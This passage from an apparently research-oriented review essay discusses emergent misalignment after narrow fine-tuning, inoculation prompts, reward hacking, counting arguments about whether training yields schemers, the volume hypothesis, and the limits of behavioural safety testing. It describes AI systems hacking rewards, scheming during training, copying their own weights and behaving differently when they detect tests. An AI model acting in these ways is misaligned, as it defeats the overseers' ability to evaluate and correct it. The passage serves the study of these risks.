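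Their explanation is that the instruction makes the Spanish less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its general behavior. Cross-entropy loss pushes up the score of the correct output in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that output. If the instruction raises p for a Spanish answer from 0.01 to 0.9, the push falls from 0.99 to 0.1, and the weights change much less.

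Two further results support this explanation. First, prompts worked only if they described the behaviour, and a similar prompt without the description did nothing. Second, the description could be indirect. After Tan and colleagues taught another model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish, "You are Bob" worked as the instruction. This worked less well for a character called Alice who wrote in capitals, so the explanation is probably incomplete.

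Tan and colleagues trained models on insecure code with the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant". When tested without the prompt, the models still wrote insecure code but were hardly misaligned on other subjects. This is close to the narrow solution that Soligo and colleagues needed a penalty to reach.

But a change of context can also hide the broad solution. Dubiński and colleagues retested GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code presented as educational. The models were almost never misaligned on the standard questions, but 7.1% of their answers were misaligned when the researchers added text about preparing materials for a class, like that in the training prompts. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero in both tests. The effect was much smaller in GPT-4o models, where only 0.3% of answers were misaligned with the same added text.

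Such a model has learned something between the narrow and the broad solution. It misbehaves on many subjects, but mainly when the prompt resembles its training data. For example, Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a dataset in which 20% of the recipes were poisonous, and all the poisonous ones were for fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but when a user said they were bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

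### Permission to cheat

Reward hacking is a common version of this problem in reinforcement learning. For example, a model may learn to pass a coding task's tests by exploiting a mistake in them, and so earn a perfect score without solving the task.

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that learning to hack rewards in the company's own training environments also made models misbehave more widely. When they told the model during training that such hacks were allowed, the wider misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%, according to Dubiński and colleagues' summary, even though the tests did not include the permission. MacDiarmid and colleagues argue that a model learns from its pretraining text to associate cheating with other bad behaviour, and that permission breaks this link.

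*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes a similar result. Models that learned to hack became more misaligned, but those trained with a prompt that presented hacking as acceptable scored much like models that had never learned to hack. The paper also tests whether a belief can replace the prompt. Fine-tuning on invented documents convinced a model that hacking is compatible with good behaviour, and the model even defended this view in debates, but it still developed emergent misalignment. A model's stated beliefs about hacking may therefore matter less than the context in which it learns to hack.

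How the model gets its training examples seems to matter too. MacDiarmid and colleagues also added the permission to finished hacking attempts and fine-tuned a model on them, but this did not prevent the misbehaviour. In their successful runs, the permission was present while the model produced the attempts.

Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions, using a prompt that asked for wrong answers. When they later used the same prompt with unrelated questions, 21.6% of the model's answers were misaligned if another model had written the training answers, compared with 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them itself. When GPT-4.1 had written the training answers, prompts that were merely similar to the training prompt no longer triggered any misalignment.

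Training on written-out reasoning also helped. For the model DeepSeek-V3.1, it lowered the rate under the training prompt from 18.4% to 3.1%. But training on the same answers with the reasoning removed lowered the rate to 6.3%, so most of the improvement must have a cause other than the reasoning.

*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) reports that Anthropic used prompts that permit unwanted behavior in some of its training of Claude Opus 4.6, and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview. The paper also cites work in which the technique gave only partial protection against reward hacking in reinforcement learning.

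One weakness is that a user can bring the bad behaviour back by typing the training prompt or something like it. Africa and Holmes replaced the English prompt with an invented word that users can't enter, and removed it from the model's vocabulary after training. In one model trained on reckless sports advice, an English prompt for the behaviour produced misaligned answers 32% of the time after the ordinary method and 0.1% of the time after theirs.

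Africa and Holmes's method did not work for flattery or harassment. In two of the three models they tested, an attacker with access to the weights could also find strings of text that restored part of the bad behaviour. They conclude that the training hides the behaviour behind an input that users can't reach, instead of deleting it.

### Does more learning simply mean more misalignment?

If the broad and narrow solutions fit the training data equally well, small changes to the training procedure might sometimes lead to the narrow one. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for this in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* and did not find it. Across several models and datasets of bad advice, misalignment mostly rose as the training loss fell.

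They then fine-tuned one model on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules, which control how the step size changes during training. Some schedules repeatedly raised the step size, which could move the model from one solution to another. They looked for any run that behaved clearly better than another despite having an equal or lower training loss. The largest such difference in behavior was small, and it shrank as they added test questions, as one would expect if it were mostly chance.

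This fits Soligo and colleagues' finding that the broad solution has the lower loss. It also means comparisons between datasets can mislead if one model has learned its data more thoroughly. But the search covered only one model and one dataset. Zhang and colleagues point out that all their runs may have ended in the same minimum, or in different minima that share the problem. Changing the schedule also gives the model no new information about other subjects, whereas the penalty and the permission prompts both change what it trains on.

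Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned models on chemistry answers that people had posted online. One dataset used the most upvoted answer to each question, and another used the most downvoted. Both datasets caused broad misalignment, although the downvoted answers caused more. The upvoted answers were presumably mostly good, so some of what researchers measure as emergent misalignment may come from models forgetting their earlier safety training.

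### Is the effect robust?

In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced emergent misalignment but found that it depended on surface features of the data. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. At first, the misalignment seemed very easy to remove, because about 40 safe examples eliminated most of it and the model stayed well behaved during the second round of training on risky advice.

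The safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers rewrote them to a similar length, the model became misaligned again in the third stage. The apparent improvement had depended largely on answer length, which is unrelated to whether the advice is safe.

Earlier work had also reported a sudden change in the fine-tuned weights when misalignment appears. Rao and colleagues saw such a spike in the first stage of training but not in later ones, and it did not match the changes in behaviour. They accept that the effect exists but conclude that published demonstrations may overstate how robust it is. Their evidence against the claim of a quick cure is much stronger than their evidence against the misalignment itself, which appeared in their own runs.

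### Is it surprising?

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, accept the effect but argue that it is ordinary generalization from the training data. They took the original model, before any bad training, and measured how similar its internal activity was on each of 822 test prompts to its average activity on the training prompts. The less similar a prompt was, the less harmful the fine-tuned model's answers to it tended to be. The average correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. (They averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and used the best layer for each model, so the link for a single prompt is probably weaker.)

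The format of the data also had a large effect. Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as computer code that returned the same advice, and rewrote insecure code as advice about programming. Data written as advice, which looks more like the test questions, caused more misalignment. Changing only the format cut the misalignment rate by 52.5% on average.

They use these results to reject the popular explanation that fine-tuning gives the model an evil character. When they instructed models to be evil, the harmfulness of the answers had almost no consistent relationship with distance from the training data (an average correlation of −0.08, against −0.75 for the fine-tuned models on the same prompts). This is good evidence against a uniform change of character, but it is compatible with a character that appears more readily when a prompt resembles the training data, which is close to how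 Dubiński and colleagues describe their models.

Li and colleagues' measure uses only the original model, so an engineer could apply it before fine-tuning to estimate which kinds of prompt are most at risk. It works less well for small changes of wording. When the researchers added random tokens (words or parts of words) to the end of a test question, its meaning barely changed, but the harmfulness of the answers varied by 51 to 74 points on a 100-point scale, depending on the model. Distance from the training data did not reliably predict which additions would make the answers worse.

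## Can we infer the likely solution by counting the possible ones?

Some AI safety researchers have tried to predict what a future model will pursue without training it, by counting the possible solutions of each kind. They argue that if nearly all the solutions that fit the training data would make the model pursue something unintended, training will probably find one of those. They mainly use this argument to predict scheming, in which a model performs well in training in order to pursue other ends later.

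### The counting argument for scheming

Joe Carlsmith gives the most careful version of the argument in *Scheming AIs* (2023). He credits earlier versions to Evan Hubinger (2022) and Mark Xu (2020).

Suppose engineers reward a model for the gold coins it collects in each episode, or attempt at a task. To score well, a model that isn't scheming has to want the coins, something that nearly always comes with them, or the reward itself. A schemer can want almost anything, as long as it still wants it after the episode ends. If it understands that training changes models that score badly, and expects a good score to protect its goal, it will collect coins whatever that goal is. So more possible schemers than non-schemers score well, and other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

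Moving the coin revealed that the game agent had learned to run to the end of the level, but the same test would not expose a schemer, because it would follow the coin. A schemer fits the training data perfectly and behaves differently only in situations where it expects to get away with it.

In Xu's version, as Carlsmith describes it, we instead pick any objective and count the models that pursue it. Most of them probably pursue it as a means to something further, because a capable model pursues many things only for that reason.

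### Strict and hazy versions

In the strict version of the counting argument, schemers outnumber the other models that score well, so training probably selects a schemer. Carlsmith doesn't rely on this version because it treats every individual model as equally likely, and training may be more likely to produce one kind of model than another.

He compares the problem to guessing where someone called Bob went for dinner. Say there are ten Chinese restaurants nearby and one Mexican one. If every restaurant is equally likely, there is a 91% chance that Bob ate Chinese food. If every cuisine is equally likely, the chance is 50%. And if Bob much prefers Mexican food, the number of Chinese restaurants hardly matters.

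Training might easily overcome even a huge majority of schemers. Suppose there are 2^100 schemer-like goals for every other goal, a ratio Carlsmith made up for illustration, and each step of gradient descent can rule out half of the schemer-like goals that remain. After 100 steps, there would be only one for every other goal, and a large training run may have more than a million steps. This calculation assumes that training favors non-schemers. If a schemer and a non-schemer give the same outputs on every example, the loss doesn't favor either, so something else would have to, such as the extra computation that scheming takes.

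The hazy version is the one that persuades Carlsmith. There seem to be many ways for a model to end up scheming and still score well, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless we have a good account of why training would avoid them all. The number of goals matters here only as a reason to take scheming seriously. By contrast, a model could also score well because it wants its developers to get a raise, but we can dismiss that possibility without an argument because it is one odd goal among very many.

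Carlsmith calls this version of the counting argument unprincipled and informal. He is also inclined to doubt scheming because it is a very specific explanation for any particular model's good score. Weighing this against the counting argument, he puts the chance of scheming at roughly 25%, given a model that pursues goals and understands its own situation.

### The same count predicts overfitting

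Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that an argument of the same form would lead us to falsely expect training to produce a network that overfits. A network has to compute a fairly specific function to predict new data well, but a network that overfits can do almost anything on new data, so there are more overfitting solutions.

For example, if 20 yes-or-no inputs are left out of the training data, there are 2^20, or 1,048,576, ways to answer them. For each one, some function gives those answers and also fits the training data perfectly. Only one of these functions is right on all 20. If training picked one at random, that function would get about half the inputs right, and would get 18 or more right only about once in 5,000 tries. Trained networks routinely do that well on tasks with a learnable pattern.

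Belrose and Pope give the example of a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of functions that fit all 992 examples has about 430 million digits. The network generalized, even though the share of these functions that get even half of the other sums right is too small for standard mathematical software to compute. Larger networks also usually generalize better than smaller ones, whereas counting functions would predict the opposite, since larger networks can express more functions that generalize badly.

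Training can also reach the bad solutions. Belrose and Pope describe work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who "poisoned" networks by adding a reward for mistakes on held-out data. The poisoned networks fitted the training data almost perfectly but got less than 53% of the test examples right, where guessing would get 50%. Their weights were often close to those of a normally trained network, which got 98.5% right.

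Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, the rule that we should give every possible outcome the same probability unless we have a reason to favour some. Its answer depends on how we divide up the outcomes, as with Bob's restaurants. If we treated every orientation of a die as equally likely, we would expect dice to come to rest on their corners. If we divided the outcomes into only "it happens" and "it doesn't", we would give every event a probability of 50%.

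A defender of the argument could apply the principle only to whatever is most fundamental. Counting goals rather than functions might make sense if a model had a separate slot for its goal and the rest of the model worked towards whatever goal was there. Belrose and Pope think such a design is unlikely, because a network that can pursue any goal has to keep a lot of information that its actual goal doesn't need. They regard a goal as only a convenient description of a pattern in behaviour, so they see no special reason to count goals. They put the chance that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

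### Does the comparison hold?

The overfitting example is a good objection to the strict counting argument, but it doesn't justify a 0.1% probability of scheming. If we reject the principle of indifference, we can no longer infer how likely a schemer is from the number of possible schemers. We still don't know which way training is biased, so a probability that low needs separate evidence that training is biased against schemers.

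Belrose and Pope briefly offer some evidence about which solutions networks favour. For instance, networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when the input changes a little, while a scheming model has to change its behaviour completely in response to a subtle cue. This is the right kind of evidence, but the tendency isn't absolute. Dubiński and colleagues' model trained on poisonous fish recipes changed its behaviour when a user mentioned a fishing trip. However, its training data taught it to distinguish fish from other food, so the result is weak evidence about a switch that no training example requires.

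A more serious problem with the comparison is that networks that avoid overfitting succeed on new data from the training distribution, where a schemer would succeed too. If we add to the 20 inputs another 20 on which a schemer would act differently, such as chances to copy its own weights to an outside computer, the intended model and the schemer still both get the first 20 right. A perfect score on those first 20 rules out all but one of the 1,048,576 ways to answer them, but it doesn't rule out the schemer. So the success of deep learning shows that training is far from a random choice among functions, but not which objective it favours.

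Belrose and Pope also cite work, covered earlier, in which accuracy on familiar data predicted accuracy on shifted data. That evidence is about accuracy under moderate shifts, and a schemer would stay accurate under those too, unless the shift gave it an opportunity to pursue its own goals.

Other critics say that Belrose and Pope's parody counts the wrong things. In the discussion below the essay, Hubinger argued that simple functions correspond to more settings of a network's parameters, so someone who counts settings would expect networks to generalize. Steven Byrnes made the same point about programs. Suppose a program is a string of 1,000 bits whose unused bits can take any value. A general rule that needs 100 bits appears in 2^900 strings, while a lookup table that needs 300 bits appears in 2^700. Even if there are a million such tables, one for each way to answer the 20 new inputs,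 a random string that fits the data almost certainly contains the rule.

Byrnes applies this count to goals. A program can specify one goal, such as helpfulness, or it can adopt whatever random bits come next as its goal. The second kind is shorter, and almost all its versions have unintended goals. If the program can also plan and understands that it is in training, every version scores well, because scheming serves any goal. This argument favours schemers without implying that models will overfit.

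The argument depends heavily on that "if". Byrnes assumes a powerful AI already capable of long-term deception, and accepts in the same comment that counting provides negligible evidence if scheming is unrealistic for other reasons. Keeping track of both the truth and a cover story also takes more computation, which would make scheming less likely if training favours fast programs.

Another commenter asked what counting still adds once every goal is weighted by its simplicity. I think it can't add much. The conclusion then depends mostly on the weights, which are useful only if training finds solutions in proportion to them. Researchers can test this for parameter settings in small networks.

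### Drawing weights at random

The volume hypothesis is that solutions that generalize well fill most of the parameter space that fits the data. If it is true, gradient descent needs no special bias toward good solutions, because a random perfect fit would usually generalize well.

*Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2023) tested this with a method called Guess and Check, which draws every weight at random and checks whether the network gets all the training examples right. If it doesn't, the method draws all the weights again. The networks that pass are a fair sample of the parameter settings that fit the data.

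Guess and Check is only practical for tiny training sets, because a random guesser gets 32 yes-or-no answers right about once in 4 billion tries. Chiang and colleagues therefore used between 2 and 32 training pictures from two categories, with a network of more than 10,000 parameters. Such a network can fit the training pictures and still get 10,000 test pictures wrong. Guess and Check nevertheless reached test accuracy similar to SGD's.

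Chiang and colleagues got that result by comparing only networks with similar training loss, after rescaling the weights to make the losses comparable. Without this matching, SGD did much better, because most of the randomly drawn networks had a higher loss.

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found that the starting weights had also lowered SGD's accuracy. They trained 2,000 networks to tell handwritten 0s from 7s using 16 examples. With Chiang and colleagues' starting weights, drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, SGD averaged 83.6% on new digits and Guess and Check 82.8%. With standard, smaller starting weights, SGD reached 96.3%. Guess and Check's accuracy didn't change, because rescaling a layer in these networks doesn't affect which answer scores highest.

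The large weights had produced large output scores, so the loss was close to zero as soon as the network got all the examples right. The gradient then almost vanished, and training effectively stopped. Peleg and Hein also used SGD to further train networks that Guess and Check had found with weights of the standard size. The networks already fitted every training example, but their test accuracy improved in almost all cases. So for training sets this small, gradient descent finds better solutions than a random draw from the perfect fits.

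### Larger training sets

Peleg and Hein's result might hold only because they used so little data. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) tested training sets of 30, 300 and 600 pictures in ten categories. The pictures showed handwritten digits (MNIST) or clothing (Fashion-MNIST), and the three networks had about 76,000 to 152,000 weights each. Every weight was either 1 or −1, so the number of possible settings was finite.

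Guess and Check was infeasible here because a random guesser would get 600 ten-way answers right once in 10^600 tries. Pakman and colleagues instead used the Wang–Landau algorithm, which physicists developed to count the states of a physical system. It moves through the parameter settings by flipping a few weights at a time and steers away from combinations of training and test accuracy that it has already visited often. The amount of steering needed gives an estimate of how many settings produce each combination. The longest run took 645 hours.

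Among the settings that fit all the training data, nearly all had close to the same test accuracy. These are the figures for the smallest network, compared with gradient descent on the full training set:

| Pictures | Training examples | Random perfect fit | Gradient descent | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 |
| Digits | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 |
| Digits | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 |
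| Clothing | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 27.1 |
| Clothing | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 14.4 |
| Clothing | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 9.1 |

Gradient descent's advantage generally shrank as the training set grew, but for the deeper network on digits it fell from 25.7 points to 8.3 and then rose to 12.6. Pakman and colleagues conclude that gradient descent's bias matters most when data are scarce, and that the architecture matters more as data increase. This would reconcile Peleg and Hein's results with those of Yang and colleagues (2026), who used larger datasets and found that typical solutions often did at least as well as those found by SGD.

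How much gradient descent's advantage shrinks depends on how we measure it. With 30 digits, the random perfect fits made 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent. With 600, they made 2.2 times as many, 25.0% against 11.5%. For clothing, however, the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4. The gap does narrow in percentage points, but the digit results alone don't suggest that it is about to close. Pakman and colleagues also point out that networks with only two possible values per weight differ from ordinary ones.

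Random draws can generalize because the number of candidates is limited, as it was in the earlier choice among ten enormous programs. Suppose a single draw has probability p of producing the correct function. The correct function always passes the check, so Guess and Check stops after at most about 1/p draws on average and has in effect chosen from about 1/p candidates. With n examples, the error on new data should be at most roughly ln(1/p)/n. If p is 2^−100 and there are 1,000 examples, this bound is about 7%.

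### Width and depth

The evidence conflicts on which networks the volume hypothesis holds for. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Slutzky and colleagues (2025) proved theorems about matrix factorization, where the model is a product of several weight matrices and has to reconstruct a table of numbers from partial information. They showed that Guess and Check falls to chance performance as the matrices get wider, but becomes perfect as the number of matrices grows.

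Suppose a two-by-two matrix has 1 and 2 in its first row, and 3 and an unknown number in its second. If the second row is a multiple of the first, the unknown number must be 6. A product of many random matrices almost always has rows that are nearly multiples of each other, so one that matches the three known numbers will also have a fourth number close to 6. In a product of a few very wide random matrices, the four numbers are almost independent, so matching three of them gives almost no information about the fourth.

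In Peleg and Hein's experiments, by contrast, random draws did about equally well at every width and got worse with depth. In Pakman and colleagues' experiments, they mostly got slightly better with width, while depth had mixed effects. The theorems describe limits in a much simpler model, so they don't contradict the experiments. But nobody can yet tell from a large network's shape whether a random perfect fit would generalize well.

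### The volume around a trained network

For large networks, researchers can't sample the perfect fits, but they can try to measure the region around a network they already have. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) start at the trained weights and move in a random direction until the network's outputs have changed by a set amount. They repeat this in many directions and use the distances to estimate the region's actual volume, which the local learning coefficient doesn't measure.

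One estimate for Pythia 31M, a small language model, puts the probability that random starting weights would land in the trained model's region at 1 in 10^360,000,000. This doesn't make the trained model an unlikely result of training, because every alternative is also extremely improbable and only the relative probabilities matter.

The comparison is hard to make accurately because, in a network with n parameters, the volume depends on distances raised to the power n. With a million parameters, a direction in which the region extends just 1% further contributes about 10^4,321 times as much to the volume. A few rare directions therefore account for most of it, and random sampling usually misses them. Scherlis and Belrose use information from the optimizer to find more of these directions, but say it's still unclear how close their estimates are to the true volume.

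They did find that a poisoned image network had a smaller volume than a normal one, even when they measured it on clean training pictures, on which the two networks behaved alike. They hope such estimates will eventually help detect scheming and other hidden behaviour, but that is a long way off. The poisoned network had to store many wrong answers, which takes up precision in the weights, and there is no evidence yet that a schemer would have a smaller volume than an honest model. If Byrnes is right that schemers are simpler to specify, a schemer might have a larger volume.

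A larger volume doesn't always mean a better solution. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) trained networks on different amounts of data and compared their volumes on a small part of it. When measured on 60 handwritten digits, a network trained on only those 60 had a much larger volume than one trained on all 60,000, but it got about 67.5% of new digits right, compared with 97.7% for the other. The better solution also fitted the 60 digits, but training on them alone never found it because its volume was so small.

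Adding data shrank both regions, but the worse solution's region shrank faster, and eventually the better solution had the largest region left. This pattern held for image classification. In modular addition and a task with points on a spiral, however, the solution that training found sometimes occupied a smaller region than the alternatives. Fan and colleagues suggest that many small regions containing the same kind of solution may add up to a large total.

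How training ends up in one region rather than another is a separate question. Scherlis and Belrose describe a strong form of the volume hypothesis, in which the probability of training ending at any setting depends only on that setting's loss and its probability before training. This is the Bayesian assumption behind the free-energy formula, and they think it's probably false for real networks. They find a weaker form more plausible, in which volume determines how likely training is to end in each region, but not where in the region it ends.

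### From accuracy to objectives

All these experiments sorted solutions by their accuracy on new data from the same source as the training data, so they can't distinguish an intended solution from a proxy that agrees with it on that data. Pakman and colleagues point out that whether a solution generalizes well depends on the test data we choose as well as on the training set.

Suppose Guess and Check draws both weights of the two-weight linear model uniformly between −1 and 1 and keeps the pairs that satisfy w1 + 2·w2 = 1 almost exactly. Every pair it keeps is also right on all new data from the training distribution, so the volume hypothesis holds as well as it could. But on the distinguishing input (1, 0), where the right answer is 1, the predictions are spread evenly between −1 and 1, and only about 5% of them are above 0.9. Even in this simple model, the predictions also depend on which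 distribution the weights are drawn from. If it is a bell curve centred on zero instead, the average prediction moves from 0 to 0.2, the same as for gradient descent from zero.

As with simplicity bias, more data of the same kind wouldn't help. If random draws produce a proxy 1,000 times as often as the intended function, and the two agree throughout the training distribution, Guess and Check finds the proxy 1,000 times as often no matter how many examples there are.

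Researchers could measure such ratios in small networks. They could train on data that two known features explain equally well, as in the pictures that paired digits with cars and trucks, and use Guess and Check or the Wang–Landau algorithm to estimate the volume of solutions that rely on each feature. Comparing those volumes with what gradient descent learns would test whether volume predicts which proxy a network learns as well as how accurate it is. Researchers can't yet run the same experiment for scheming, because a network small enough to sample at random is far too small to plan or to detect that it is in training.

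## How much can further tests of behaviour settle?

An engineer who can't predict which solution training will find can still test the finished model. More tests on inputs like those used in training put a tighter limit on how often the model fails on such inputs. To find out how it behaves in other situations, or what objective it pursues, the engineer needs different inputs and usually some assumptions about the model.

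### What a clean record supports

If a model passes 3,000 independent tests without a failure, the tester can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 0.1%. Statisticians call this the rule of three: after n passes with no failures, the limit is about 3/n. The same reasoning gave the limit of 0.3% for 1,000 fresh examples. The limit applies only to inputs from the same source as the tests. The tests also have to be a random sample, so 3,000 rewordings of one question would not count as 3,000 tests.

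Many public safety tests are too small to support even this claim. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) considers a model that gives harmful answers 0.1% of the time. Such a model would pass all 313 prompts in the StrongREJECT suite 73% of the time. The largest of the eight suites in the comparison has 2,100 prompts, and a model that passes them all could still give harmful answers 0.14% of the time.

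Ruling out rarer failures takes proportionally more tests. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) points out that engineers have long known this. To get the limit on the failure rate down to one in a million, a tester needs about 3 million passes. Low failure rates matter for widely used models, since a rate of 0.1% means about 1,000 failures in a million conversations. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) estimates failure rates by running the same prompts repeatedly. It reports that models with similar benchmark scores can differ about tenfold in their expected number of failures.

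Testers can also try to extrapolate. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) starts from the probability that each test query produces the bad behaviour, then extends the trend in the ten worst queries to the much larger number the model will get in use. Suppose the worst of 100 queries produces the behaviour once in 9 million attempts, and the worst of 10,000 does so once in 3,000. The logarithm of the probability has halved, and if it halves again, the worst of a million queries will produce the behaviour about once in 55 attempts. The forecast fails if the trend changes, and a small test set may not contain any of the extreme queries that would reveal the change.

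Testers can also estimate how often further sessions will show a kind of failure that the tests missed. If 30 kinds of failure each turned up exactly once in 3,000 sessions, a classical estimate is that 30/3,000, or 1%, of further sessions will show a new kind. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) develops an upper bound on this share that remains valid no matter when the tester decides to stop. This bound also covers only sessions from the source that the tester sampled.

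### One distinguishing input

In the linear model with two weights, infinitely many solutions pass a billion ordinary tests, but only the intended one also gives the right answer on the input (1, 0).

Some distinguishing inputs are much more useful than others. The pure proxy, which outputs half of x2, is wrong by 1 on (1, 0) but by only 0.005 on (1, 1.99). A tester who used only the second input and tolerated errors of up to 0.01 would accept the proxy.

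One test is enough here because the tester knows the model is linear. A large network could be right on (1, 0) and wrong on (2, 0). To conclude anything about untested inputs, the tester has to assume something about how the model's answers to different inputs are related.

### Many rewards, one best behaviour

Testers often want to know an agent's objective as well as its behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning is the study of how to infer an agent's reward function, which assigns a number to each step it takes, from its behaviour. The basic difficulty, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell pointed out in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), is that many reward functions can make the same behaviour the best one. A reward of zero everywhere is always among them, because it makes every behaviour equally good.

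Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out exactly which changes to a reward function leave the best behaviour the same. Suppose a mouse can walk from A to B and then to C, where there is cheese, and each step's reward counts 0.9 times as much as the one before. One reward function gives 1 for reaching the cheese and 0 for everything else. Another gives 4.5 for walking from A to B, −4 for the step to the cheese, −5 for going back to A and −0.5 for each step spent waiting at B. The direct route from A totals 0.9 under both functions (0.9 × 1 under the first and 4.5 − 0.9 × 4 under the second). Going back and forth adds nothing to the total, so the best plan is the same.

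This ambiguity is harmless, because changes of this kind preserve the best behaviour in every environment. Other ambiguities matter as soon as the environment changes. Suppose a lever takes the mouse to room X or room Y with equal probability. One reward function gives 1 for either room, and another gives 100 for X and −98 for Y. Both average 1, so we can't tell from the mouse's use of the lever which one it has. But if the lever is rewired to always lead to Y, pulling it gives 1 under the first function and −98 under the second.

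Skalse and colleagues proved that when an action has different effects in a new environment, a reward function that fits all the original behaviour can give that action any average reward there. This holds even with unlimited data, but it assumes the reward can depend on where the agent ends up. An agent's behaviour also puts almost no limit on the rewards in places it never visits.

Behaviour can be more informative when it includes mistakes. Suppose a person compares two attempts at a task and sometimes picks the worse one, but less often when the gap in value is large. In the standard model, with one choice of scale, the person picks the better attempt 73% of the time if the gap is 1 and 88% if it is 2. Many such comparisons therefore reveal how much better one attempt is, while a person who never made a mistake would reveal only which is better. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement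 learning*, by Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, similarly resolves the ambiguity for problems in which the agent also gains from keeping its choices varied.

### Is it the goal or the planning?

The results so far assume that the tester knows how the agent turns its reward into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption. They were interested in people, whose planning is imperfect in systematic ways, but the argument applies to any agent of unknown competence. They describe an agent by a reward function and a planner, the procedure that turns the reward into behaviour. Any reward function then fits any behaviour, given a suitable planner. A mouse that always runs to the corner could

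- want to be in the corner and choose its actions well;
- want to be anywhere else and always choose the worst action;
- want nothing and have a fixed habit of running there.

Preferring simple explanations doesn't help. Reversing both the reward and the planner takes only a few extra instructions, so the second explanation is about as simple as the first. The third needs little more than a description of the behaviour, which any explanation must be able to produce. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that such absurd explanations are among the simplest, and that a realistic account of a partly rational agent is longer. Simplicity depends on the language used to measure it, as with "grue", so they make this claim only for "reasonable" programming languages.

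Watching the mouse in more mazes doesn't help either, because the competing explanations can predict the same behaviour in every maze. The difference between them is unimportant for predicting the mouse as it is now, but it matters to someone who wants to help the mouse get what it wants, or to predict what it would do if it became better at planning.

The experiments on goal misgeneralization also rely on an assumption about planning. When an agent skilfully passes every obstacle and then ignores the coin, researchers conclude that it wasn't pursuing the coin, because an agent that capable would have reached it. The conclusion is sensible, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that behaviour alone cannot justify the assumption behind it.

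### Choosing the environment

If the tester can assume that the agent plans well, testing it in carefully chosen environments narrows down its possible rewards. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of an agent that always takes the shortest route to a square x in a maze. Perhaps only x is rewarding, or another square on the way, y, is rewarding too. The tester can find out by moving the walls. If the agent goes to y when y is at most 4 steps away and x is at least 11 steps away, then y must be rewarding, and the distances indicate how its reward compares with that of x.

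A tester with complete control over the environment can measure an agent's rewards in few experiments. Suppose there are 1,000 states, with rewards from 0 to 1. The tester first splits the states into 500 pairs, has the agent choose within every pair at once, and pairs up the winners for the next round. Ten rounds find the best state, and ten more find the worst. The tester then has the agent choose, for every other state at once, between staying there and taking a gamble between the best and worst states. Adjusting the odds seven times locates each reward to within 0.01, for a total of 27 experiments.

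Real testers have less control. When they can only move walls, Amin and Singh's method picks the maze guaranteed to rule out the largest share of the remaining reward functions. Amin and Singh simulated agents in grids of 100 squares with rewards of up to 10. When only one maze was used, the largest error in estimating any square's reward averaged more than 5, even with the best of the standard methods they tried.

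### When a model can respond to signs of a test

Experiments like these also assume that an agent wants the same things during a test as in ordinary use. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, studies what happens if its behaviour can depend on signs that it is being tested, such as the style of the prompts. The model needn't understand what the signs mean. The theorem has three assumptions:

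- the tester sees the model's behaviour in only a finite set of interactions;
- the possible models include some that respond to signs of a test;
- two of the possible models behave identically in every tested interaction but differently elsewhere.

Under these assumptions, no test of behaviour within that set can tell the two models apart. Both give every tested response with the same probability, so every possible test record is equally likely under either model. A clean record therefore shows only that a model belongs to the class of models that comply under test.

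The theorem follows almost entirely from the third assumption, since two models that behave identically in every test get the same results. The second assumption explains why such pairs are plausible and why more tests with the same signs don't help. Santos-Grueiro presents the theorem as a conditional limit on what tests can prove, not as a reason to stop testing.

In one simulation, tests did not reveal a large difference between two agents. Each agent had to cross a bridge over lava, and every bridge in the test levels had visible guardrails. One agent always crossed carefully. The other crossed carefully when it saw guardrails and otherwise took a risky shortcut. Over 100,000 test runs each, the first agent failed 0.009% of the time and the second 0.008%. When half the bridges had no guardrails, the first failed 0.024% of the time and the second 48.4%. Santos-Grueiro also showed that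 a real language model can behave differently depending on whether its input contains signs of a test.

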